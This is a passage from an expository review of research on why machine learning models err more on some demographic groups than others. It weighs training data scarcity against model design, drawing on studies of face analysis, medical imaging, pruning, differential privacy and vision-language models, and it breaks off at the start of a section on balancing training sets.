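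Most of the research on this problem defines groups by the attribute alone, such as all women, rather than by label and attribute together.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same population and training one model on each. For a given input, the main prediction is the average of these models' outputs, or their majority vote if they output labels. The optimal prediction is the best guess that anyone could make from the recorded information. The three parts are then:

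- Noise is the error of the optimal prediction. It exists because people with identical records can have different outcomes.
- Bias is the error of the main prediction relative to the optimal one. (This is the statistical meaning of the word and has nothing to do with prejudice.)
- Variance is the average error of the individual models relative to their main prediction.

For squared error, the parts simply add up:

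$$\text{error}_g = N_g + B_g + V_g.$$

Bias, variance and noise have different remedies. High bias means the model class can't fit the group well, so the developer should try a more flexible one. If variance is high, the developer should collect more examples of the group. Neither a better model nor more examples will reduce noise, so the developer has to measure something else about each person. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have the same expected error on both unless it gets extra information or has more bias or variance than the optimal classifier.

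Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Stays vary around each group's mean with a variance of 36, and the two means are five days apart. The training set has 900 patients from the large group and 4 from the small one. If the model predicts the average of each group's training examples, it has no bias, and its variance is 36 divided by the number of examples in that group. The expected squared error is 36.04 for the large group and 45 for the small one. The table shows how various changes affect the small group.

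| Model and data | Noise | Bias | Variance | Error on small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averages, 4 examples | 36 | 0 | 9 | 45 |
| Separate averages, 8 examples | 36 | 0 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| One average for everyone, 4 examples | 36 | 24.8 | 0.04 | 60.8 |
| Separate averages, 4 examples, surgery recorded | 18 | 0 | 9 | 27 |

In the third row, the model can't distinguish the groups, so it predicts close to the large group's mean for everyone. Doubling the small group would lower this error only from 60.8 to 60.6. In the last row, the hospital also records whether each patient had surgery. Half of them did, and this explains half of the variation. The model now has only two examples for each average, but the new measurement still helps far more than doubling the group.

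The sum is less simple when the model outputs labels. Suppose 90% of the patients with a certain record are ill, and 80% of the models predict "ill" for that record. The expected error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. With more data, all the models might agree on "ill", and the error would fall to 10%. But if 80% of the models predict "healthy", the error is 74%, and making them unanimous would raise it to 90%. Variance therefore lowers the error on inputs where most models are wrong, and more data of the same kind can raise it. Many errors from spurious correlations are of this kind, and they count as bias in this scheme, although a larger model often doesn't fix them.

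Developers can estimate variance by retraining on random subsets of their data. Bias and noise are harder to estimate because the optimal prediction is usually unknown, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. To address this, Chen and colleagues trained on increasingly large samples and fitted the curve $\alpha_g n_g^{-\beta_g} + \delta_g$ to each group's error, where $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group. The first term shrinks as $n_g$ grows, and the second combines the noise with any bias that would remain with unlimited data.

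Chen and colleagues used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in missed high earners by 40%. From fitted curves, they estimated that a gap of about 4 points would remain even with unlimited data, so too few examples explained only part of it. The gap was widest among managers and executives, where the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women but 15.7% of the men. They suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories could help.

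In a second dataset, a group's size was a poor guide to its error. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from their clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. On a third task, predicting the ratings in book reviews, the squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The curves suggested that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender could close this gap completely.

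### What doubling a small group buys

These curves ignore what a model learns about one group from the others. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for the total number of examples, $n$:

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g.$$

The constant $\sigma_g^2$ scales the part of the loss that only the group's own examples can reduce, and $\tau_g^2$ scales the part that examples from any group can reduce. The exponents $p$ and $q$ determine how fast these parts shrink, and $\delta_g$ is the loss that more examples cannot remove. The law applies only once a group has some minimum number of examples.

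Rolf and colleagues derive a formula of this kind for a linear model in which all groups share weights but each has its own constant. Every example helps to estimate the shared weights, so the error in those weights depends on $n$. Only the group's own examples help to estimate its constant, which adds an error proportional to $1/n_g$. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, $\tau_g$ is zero. If the groups don't differ in ways that affect the prediction, $\sigma_g$ is zero, and only the total number of examples matters.

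For example, suppose a group has 100 of the 10,000 training examples, and let $\sigma_g^2 = 1$, $\tau_g^2 = 5$, $p = q = 0.5$ and $\delta_g = 0.05$. Its loss is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20. Collecting 100 more examples of the group lowers the loss to about 0.170, while collecting 9,900 more examples of the other groups lowers it only to about 0.185. Doubling the group again, from 200 to 400, lowers the loss by about 0.021, compared with 0.030 for the first doubling, and no amount of data lowers it below 0.05.

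Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets, with separate exponents for each group. Doubling the number of examples from a group multiplies that group's own term by $2^{-p}$, which gives the last column below.

| Task | Group | Fitted $p$ | Fall in the group's own term after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pictured thing move by air or land? | animals | 0.47 | 28% |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | patients aged 55 or over | 0.20 | 13% |
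| Is a skin lesion malignant? | patients under 55 | 0.13 | 9% |
| What rating does a book review give? | history books | 0.074 | 5% |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | women | 0.018 | 1% |

In the first two rows, the other two terms are close to zero, so the percentage applies to the whole loss. A loss of 20% would fall to about 14.4% for the animals and 17.4% for the older patients. Halving the loss would take 4.4 times as many images of animals but 32 times as many images of older patients. Images of older patients also helped the model with younger ones, but not the other way round.

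These numbers are rough because quite different parameters can fit the same results, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact values. Their finding from varying the group shares at a fixed training-set size is more robust. Reweighting and group DRO helped most when one group was very scarce, but they helped less than a better mix of real examples did. That makes sense if the problem is variance, since giving more weight to the same few examples adds no information about the group.

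### Gender Shades and its successors

The best-known case of a small group with a high error rate comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Two existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist provided the final skin-type labels. The table gives the percentage of faces that each program labelled wrongly in 2017.

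| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photograph quality explained the difference, because the European pictures tended to have higher resolution. They looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose photographs were consistently good and who had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and nobody else.

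The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the audit couldn't show that scarce examples caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru thought skin colour might not be the whole explanation, because darker skin could go along with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were also rare in the training data.

Researchers repeated the audit in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The difference in error rate between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women and made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Rolf and colleagues cite the improvements as an example of targeted data collection that often raised overall accuracy too. They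 are probably right, since some of the companies emphasized their training data when they announced the updates, but the companies did not publish enough detail to rule out other changes.

Face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, has since become far more accurate, but it still does worse on women than on men and worse on Black people than on white people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) puts the error rate at about one in 1,000 under good conditions. It lists unbalanced training data as one of several causes of the group differences.

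How much of this is due to scarcity depends on the type of error. According to *FRTE Demographics*, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a face recognition system can wrongly match two different people even when the photographs are excellent, and one possible reason is that their demographic group was under-represented in training. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend strongly on image quality. For example, a camera may underexpose dark skin or point at the wrong angle for a very tall person, and more training examples would not correct either problem.

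In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and group differences were also falling among the newest programs submitted to NIST for estimating age from a face. The weaker group isn't always the one earlier audits suggest. One new program's false negative rate was 12.8% for men and 6.0% for women.

### When more images of women did not help women

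Controlled experiments in medicine are a better test of scarcity because researchers can change only the training data. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained networks to detect diseases in two large collections of chest X-rays, NIH and CheXpert. The training sets had a fixed size and contained 0%, 50% or 100% women. The test sets had equal numbers of women and men.

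The mix of women and men in the training data affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases, but it could not explain all of the gaps between the sexes. For most combinations of disease and dataset, the sex in the majority did not always do better. On NIH, the networks detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in men than in women even when every training image showed a woman. On CheXpert, the pattern was reversed in favor of women.

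Anatomy could have explained the gap. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that even radiologists can find women's chest X-rays harder to read, because breast tissue casts a shadow that may hide part of the lung. Weng and colleagues tested this explanation by cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, and the gap remained. They also trained networks on one dataset and tested them on the other. For pneumothorax, a large gap appeared only when the test images came from NIH, whichever dataset the network had trained on. This suggests that much of the gap comes from something in the NIH images or their labels, possibly label errors, and that training on more women would not remove it.

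In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) trained one network on men only and another on equally many women to outline organs in abdominal CT scans, then tested both on each sex. In one of their two datasets, AMOS, the network trained on men outlined women's left kidneys better than the network trained on women. Its overlap with the correct outline was 1.25% higher, and a measure of its largest boundary errors was about a quarter as large. In the other dataset, training on women instead of men lowered the overlap for men's kidneys by about 6%.

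Čevora and colleagues suggest that variety in the training examples matters more than recorded sex. In the dataset where men fared worse, kidney volume had a standard deviation of 80 mL in men and 69 mL in women, so training on men exposed a network to a wider range of kidneys. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across a small number of training sets, and men and women may also have differed in unrecorded ways.

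The effect of having few examples also varies by task. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), networks trained on both sexes tended to perform better on men whatever the share of women in the training data, but results for each sex were best when the network was trained on that sex alone.

### Predicting which groups need their own examples

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a rule that would predict these differences. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then fine-tuned its last layer on a new set of fixed size. For each attribute, they made 11 versions of this set, varying one group's share of the examples from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They used three real datasets (chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments) and a set of coloured handwritten digits.

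The slope of a straight line fitted to a group's accuracy against its share of the training set measures how much the group benefits from its own examples. On the real datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by about 14 points as the group goes from absent to making up the entire set. For older and younger patients in the chest X-rays, the slope was close to zero, so the model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had been fine-tuned on any. For skin images from one source, leaving out that source lowered accuracy by almost 10 points.

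Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit from added data. Groups that were scarce in the original training data did not consistently gain more than others. For example, X-rays showing a support device made up less than 20% of that data, but adding more did not reduce the loss on them. A group's gain also did not depend consistently on whether the starting model did badly on it or whether its mix of labels was uneven.

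Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis instead. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, which the last layer uses to make a decision. Suppose ill women have nearly the same representations as ill men, and healthy women nearly the same as healthy men. Then the last layer learns as much about women from an example of a man as from an example of a woman, and the proportion of each in the training data doesn't matter. If women's and men's representations are far apart, the last layer needs examples from both groups.

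They measure the separation by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_S |\mu(S) - \nu(S)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the distance between the two groups' representations, among test examples with the same label. Now compare two last layers, trained on different mixes of the groups but on top of the same fixed representation. If $A'$ and $A''$ are their overall accuracies and $A'_g$ and $A''_g$ their accuracies on group $g$, the theorem gives

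$$|A'_g - A''_g| \le 2\varepsilon + |A' - A''|.$$

The proof uses the fact that, for each label, a classifier is right whenever the representation falls in a certain region. The probability of falling in that region differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between one group and everyone with that label, so each classifier's accuracy on the group is within $\varepsilon$ of its overall accuracy. Comparing two classifiers uses this bound twice, which adds at most $2\varepsilon$ to the difference between their overall accuracies. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the overall accuracies differ by one point, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most five points.

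The argument works if each label is equally common in both groups, or if accuracy is an average over the labels, as in the main experiments. Otherwise it can fail. For example, if half of all patients are ill but almost everyone in one group is, a classifier that always answers "ill" has the same overall accuracy as one that always answers "healthy". But in that group, the first is almost always right and the second almost always wrong, even if the two groups have identical representations for each label.

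The bound also doesn't guarantee that the mix matters when the distance is large, only that it hardly matters when the distance is small. The case for the full hypothesis therefore depends on the experiments.

The clearest case uses the coloured digits, where the model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even, which doesn't depend on whether it is red or green. The representations of red and green digits were about as close as those of two random groups, and accuracy stayed flat as the mix of colours changed. The representations of digits under 5 and digits over 5 were about twice as far apart (a distance of 0.17), and accuracy on each set dropped sharply as its share fell. The groups had the same label balance, starting accuracy and share of the original data, so none of the three rival explanations could account for the difference.

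On the real datasets, groups with more distinct representations also tended to benefit more from their own examples. Alloula and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained whole networks, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. The evidence that separation causes the effect is weaker. Adding a penalty during the first round of training reduced the distance between groups' representations by about 13%, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00, but the slope was already close to zero. The distance is also hard to estimate for small groups and tends to come out too high, and one group in the skin data had only 60 examples.

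In a final case study, they fine-tuned two large chest X-ray models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Other researchers had trained each on more than a million images, CheXagent with paired text and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 without. In both models, the representations differed most by how the X-ray was taken, such as the view or the procedure, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. Consistent with the hypothesis, balancing the fine-tuning set by gender or race changed accuracy little, whereas balancing it by view or procedure raised accuracy by two to three points. That gain is an average over groups, so the worst group may have gained more or less. A hospital could use such measurements to decide which images to collect if it has group labels and access to the model's representations.

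However, broad categories can hide differences. Even if the share of white patients makes no difference to a model, the model may still need more examples of a smaller ethnic group among the other patients. The experiments also kept the total number of examples fixed, whereas a developer who collects more data increases it. And they varied how common an attribute was without changing how often it occurred with each label, so they don't show that balancing is useless against a spurious correlation. For example, adding ordinary photographs of men to CelebA would add few blond men.

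## How much of the gap comes from the model's design

Jain and colleagues prefer to change the data partly because they think the data often causes the gap. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made a stronger claim in 2020, after an image-sharpening program turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. He said that machine learning systems are biased when their data is biased, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes this view as popular among AI researchers.

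*Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (Hooker, 2021) disagrees, arguing that a model can amplify the bias in its data and that some designs amplify it more than others. Hooker adds that repairing the data is difficult because the developer has to know in advance which attributes cause the harm, then label those attributes and every proxy for them, such as a surname that suggests someone's ethnicity. Changing the design may be easier than collecting comprehensive data.

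Researchers can test whether the model's design or its training data affects the gap by changing one, keeping the other fixed, and seeing whether the gap changes. Both can matter. Compton and colleagues changed the data by adding data from more hospitals, while Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues changed the model by varying its size.

### Compressing a trained model

Developers often compress networks to run on phones and other small devices, for example by pruning, which removes most of the weights. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, 30 at each of several levels of pruning. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table below shows how the errors in each group changed, with the third column calculated from the other two.

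| Group | Error without pruning | Error with 95% pruned | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men | 0.93% | 1.4% | 49.5% |
| Non-blond women | 4.12% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| Blond men | 62.65% | 67.9% | 8.4% |
| Blond women | 19.09% | 26.8% | 40.3% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize the first two rows and conclude that compression amplifies bias against scarce groups. But the 49.5% increase for non-blond men is less than half a percentage point. Accuracy for blond men, the worst group, fell by about 5 points, while accuracy for blond women fell by almost 8, so the gap between them narrowed slightly. Pruning lowered worst-group accuracy, but the unpruned model already made most of the errors on that group.

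The harm from pruning also depends on the data. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) shows that unbalanced datasets leave a model with larger gradients for some groups than for others, and that these differences largely determine which groups pruning hurts most.

### Training with privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can influence a model, so that the model reveals little about whether a particular person was in the data. The usual training procedure works like this:

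1. Calculate the gradient separately for each example in a small batch.
2. Shorten every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit to that limit.
3. Add the gradients together, add random noise, and update the weights with the result.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested the effect on handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training set from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. With ordinary training, the network recognized 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With differentially private training, it still recognized 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s.

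A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the network depended heavily on each one's gradient. During private training, the average gradient length for the 8s never settled below about 110, compared with about 11 for the common digits. Gradients were shortened to a length of at most 1, which left less than a hundredth of a typical gradient for an 8 but about an eleventh for a common digit. The added noise then obscured much of what remained. With only the shortening or only the noise, accuracy on the 8s was still 93%.

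Accuracy also fell more for darker-skinned faces when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Scarcity did not always have this effect, though. Reptiles were relatively rare in a set of wildlife photographs, but the private model recognized them well.

In this case, the choice of training procedure also rules out a common data fix, because the privacy guarantee does not hold if the developer repeats or reweights the examples of a small group. The developer could still collect more real examples.

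*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) offers one explanation for the effects of both compression and privacy. Natural data contain many rare types of example, and a model has to memorize some of their labels to come close to the best possible accuracy. Anything that limits memorization therefore lowers accuracy most on rare types. Whether memorization helps depends on what the model memorizes. Remembering the only dog of a rare breed in the training set helps with the next dog of that breed, but in Waterbirds, where memorization hurts the small groups, remembering the branches behind one waterbird doesn't help with the next.

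### Choosing among finished models

The gap can also change when the data and the design stay the same. In *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) trained the same chest X-ray network 50 times from the same starting weights, changing only the order of the images.

For each condition, they compared the 50 networks' AUCs and the gap between the sexes in the share of ill patients each network detected. The AUC never varied by more than 0.023, but for one condition the gap varied by 22.6 percentage points. The test data had as few as about 50 examples per sex for a condition, and with 50 patients a change of that size is only about 11 people. Each network also had its own threshold for calling a patient ill, which may have added to the variation. Even so, a hospital that chose among these networks by AUC would leave the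 size of the gap largely to chance.

The choice of metric matters as well. Forde and colleagues discuss three imaginary cancer classifiers:

| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| B | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| C | 86% | 86% | 86% |

A has the highest overall accuracy, B the highest worst-group accuracy and C the smallest gap. In an earlier survey, most people picked A as the fairest. Forde and colleagues argue that B could be better for breast cancer, which is far more common in women, if it missed fewer cases overall. The accuracies alone don't show whether it did, because they count missed cancers and false alarms alike as errors.

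### Searching for a better architecture

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 architectures for face identification, the task of finding another photograph of the same person in a collection. They used two gender-balanced datasets and varied the loss and the optimizer, for a total of 355 training runs.

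They measured the gap by rank disparity, the difference between the average ranks of images of men and images of women. An image's rank is the number of photographs of other people that the network places closer to it than a photograph of the same person. Networks with similar error often had quite different disparities. Among those with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2.

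Dooley and colleagues then ran an automatic search over 729 architectures, along with the loss, optimizer and learning rate. On VGGFace2, the network it found had an error of 3.66% and a disparity of 0.23, compared with 3.56% and 0.27 for the best existing architecture, so the gain was small. On CelebA, the best new network had an error of 3.22% and a disparity of 1.96. This improvement looks larger, but its size is unclear because the paper gives the error of ArcFace, a standard method, as 4.35% in one place and 11.30% in another.

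From these results, Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in the architectures. They also cite earlier work in which face recognition networks had similar biases before any training. Training data can't explain a gap in an untrained network, but the test photographs could, if one group's pictures are harder to match. Balancing the number of men and women in the training data also doesn't make their photographs equally informative. The experiments show that design can change the gap, but they don't rule out a contribution from the data.

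One of their comparisons suggests that data and architecture can't be judged separately. Randomly changing some training labels in the group with higher accuracy reduced rank disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 on one of the new CelebA networks, but raised it from 2.27 to 5.46 on the second and from 1.96 to 4.50 on the third.

### What training prefers when the data allow a choice

Several rules can often fit the same training set, and the training procedure determines which one the model learns. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest one, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

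*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data in which any one of several features could predict the label. In one dataset, a single threshold on the simple feature separated the labels, while the labels alternated across five bands of each complex feature. To see which features the trained networks relied on, the experimenters shuffled one kind at a time among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the AUC to 0.5, no better than guessing. Shuffling all the complex features left it at 1.0, so the networks had ignored them. The result was the same for several architectures and optimizers, and increasing the number of complex features did not change it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such work relied on partly artificial datasets because it had no general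 definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

Preferences other than simplicity also matter. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a problem in which the core and spurious features are equally simple. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the core feature is the label itself. The spurious feature is a number ten times as large as the core feature, and it has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. Each input also contains 298 numbers of random noise. A linear model could reach perfect accuracy by using the core feature alone.

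A model trained on 1,000 examples in the standard way labelled all of them correctly. On new data, it was right for about 90% of the examples that followed the correlation but only about 30% of the exceptions. The model had 300 weights, fewer than the training examples, so extreme size did not cause the gap.

The standard loss caused the gap. A model's margin on an example is $y f(x)$, its output multiplied by the label, which is positive when the model is right. The standard loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In the proof by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, this leads a linear model that can fit all the data toward the weights with the smallest norm that give every example some fixed margin.

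The spurious feature is ten times as large as the core feature, so it needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect on the output. As in Idrissi and colleagues' toy problem, a model can therefore use the spurious feature and memorize a few exceptions with a smaller weight norm than it would need to use the core feature.

Puli and colleagues prove that the shortest solution depends more on the spurious feature than on the core one when the exceptions are few enough, the spurious feature is large enough and there are enough noise numbers. They also prove that if a linear model has fewer weights than examples, it can give every example the same margin only by using the core feature alone. This suggests changing the loss to favor equal margins. One of their versions is

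$$\log\big(1+e^{-y f(x)}\big) + \lambda f(x)^2.$$

The second term penalizes large outputs, with a strength set by $\lambda$, so increasing a margin eventually increases the loss. This loss raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments. Much of the CelebA gain may come from tuning. Standard training's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the penalty on weights, and Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% using standard training.

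So the loss can make a model neglect a perfect core feature. But the skew in the data is also part of the cause, despite the title's advice not to blame dataset shift. The theorem requires the exceptions to be less than a tenth of the training set. If they were half of it, the spurious feature would not help predict the label.

### Changing both across 194 models

Public collections of models now let researchers compare many combinations of data and design. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models trained on images paired with text. These models classify an image by choosing the description that fits it best, without further training on the task. In one of the tests, UrbanCars, they classify cars as city or country types. The background and a second object can each suggest the wrong type, which gives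 eight groups.

Larger models were generally better at ordinary image recognition. However, model size had almost no correlation with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05), while the amount of training data had a correlation of 0.41. Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, and the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average. They conclude that training data is the more reliable way to improve worst-group accuracy.

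The average change is small because large gains and losses mostly cancel out. Worst-group accuracy rose or fell by about 20 points per comparison, on average. In one family of models trained on the same data, it fell from 82.4% to 34.4% as model size increased. Model size seems to matter a great deal, but a developer can't predict whether increasing it will help or hurt. Some of this variation may be chance, like the variation between X-ray networks.

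The evidence for the effect of training data also needs careful reading. Sarridis and colleagues attribute a 25-point difference between a curated dataset and an unfiltered one to curation alone, but they compare averages over models that were not all of the same design. In another comparison, models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars.

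Their comparisons of patch size are more informative. These models divide an image into square patches before processing it, and larger patches keep less detail. The table gives worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars for CLIP-family models of the same nominal size.

| Training data | 16-pixel patches | 32-pixel patches | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-400M | 51.2% | 29.6% | −21.6 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% | −16.8 |
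| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% | −14.4 |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2% | 70.4% | +9.2 |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% | −1.2 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8% | 69.2% | −1.6 |

The choice of dataset makes a difference of up to 20 points with small patches and up to 41 with large ones. Large patches seriously hurt performance only in the models trained on the smallest datasets, which have 400 million pairs each. In these results, the effect of the dataset depends on patch size and vice versa, but six datasets are too few to establish a rule.

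Other comparisons also find that data matters a lot, although they measure a different kind of bias. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely 131 models associated social groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of dataset predicted the strength of these associations, while architecture and model size had no significant effect. But only 17 of the models used a convolutional image network, and the rest used transformers, so the study had limited ability to detect an effect of architecture.

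The best data for one measure can be the worst for another. Datasets filtered by a neural network produced the strongest associations in the study by Ghate and colleagues, but one of them, DFN-5B, gave the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA in the study by Sarridis and colleagues. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples narrowed differences in performance but did not weaken associations between gender and occupation.

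### Why the data's share may have no single value

Suppose a developer wants to know what percentage of a gap comes from the data. The table below gives invented worst-group errors that follow the pattern Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found with a reweighted loss. Large models have the lowest error when the groups are balanced and the highest when they are not.

| | Small model | Large model |
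|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 25% | 20% |
| Skewed data | 30% | 55% |

Going from a small model on balanced data to a large model on skewed data raises the error by 30 points. If we change the data first, the error rises by 5 points and changing the model then adds 25, so the data seem to cause a sixth of the increase. If we change the model first, the error falls by 5 points and changing the data then adds 35, so the data seem to cause more than the whole increase.

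Neither order is more correct. On their own, the two changes have effects of 5 and −5 points, which cancel out, so all 30 points come from combining them. Averaging the two orders assigns 20 points to the data and 10 to the model, but that split is only a convention. The answer also depends on what is held fixed, such as the training loss. With standard training instead of the reweighted loss, small models also do badly on skewed data, so the same calculation would give the data a larger share of the gap.

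The experiment on handwritten digits has the same structure:

| | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 examples (the 2s) | 99% | 98% |
| 500 examples (the 8s) | 97% | 77% |

Accuracy is 2 points lower with scarcity alone, 1 point lower with privacy alone, and 22 points lower with both. The comparison is imperfect because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose the digit 8 because the network was already less accurate on it, but that initial difficulty can't explain most of the extra 19 points.

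We can answer the narrower question of how much worst-group accuracy would change if the developer altered one thing and kept everything else the same. For the private model, restoring the missing 8s would probably recover most of the 20 points lost to privacy, and so would turning off the privacy protection. Both estimates can be right, even though they add up to far more than the 20 points lost.

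### Responsibility and repair

Where a bias arises does not determine who is responsible for it. Stinson separates these questions and lists several stages at which bias can enter a system, including the choice of problem, data collection, algorithm design, model building and use. A dataset may be skewed because someone was careless or because of wider inequalities that no individual collector caused. A developer who knows that the data are skewed can still be responsible for choosing a design that makes the effect worse.

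It also doesn't determine where the repair should happen. Stinson gives the example of Toronto-area school boards that assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. Teachers were slow to arrive for the last classes, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks to start. The list of names had no errors to correct, but the boards could have used a different order.

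Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021) support Hooker with a related point in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*. Data about people often reflect existing inequalities, so developers can't always get a perfectly balanced dataset and may need to change the algorithm. *Bias in the Machine?* agrees that developers rarely have the knowledge and labels needed to repair the data, but it also objects that treating fairness as a technical quantity to optimize can leave out the wider system in which people use the model, whichever part of the model a developer changes.

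Hooker's point about labels also applies to many changes in design. Dooley and colleagues needed gender labels to search for architectures with a lower disparity, and Hooker and colleagues needed them to measure which groups compression had harmed. The losses that Puli and colleagues propose are a partial exception. The loss shown above used no group labels for training or for choosing settings, yet it raised worst-group accuracy over standard training by about 7 to 13 points on the three benchmarks. Measuring that improvement still required group labels on the test data.

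## Balancing the training set

The simplest change to the training data is to balance the classes, which requires only class labels, or the groups, which also requires group labels. In either case, the developer can discard examples from the larger classes or groups (subsampling) or draw examples from the smaller ones more often (reweighting). Idrissi and colleagues compared all four combinations with standard training, Just Train Twice and group DRO.

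Group balancing removes a spurious correlation, but class balancing does not. In CelebA, the odds of blond hair are 0.32 to 1 for women and 0.02 to 1 for men. If we discard non-blond people at random until both classes have 24,267 images, the odds become about 1.82 to 1 for women and 0.12 to 1 for men. This reduces a classifier's bias towards predicting non-blond, which helps its accuracy on blond men. But a woman's odds are still 15 times a man's, so gender is as informative as before. If we balance the groups instead, the odds are 1 to 1 for both women and men, and gender no longer helps to predict hair colour.

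### Results on the four benchmarks

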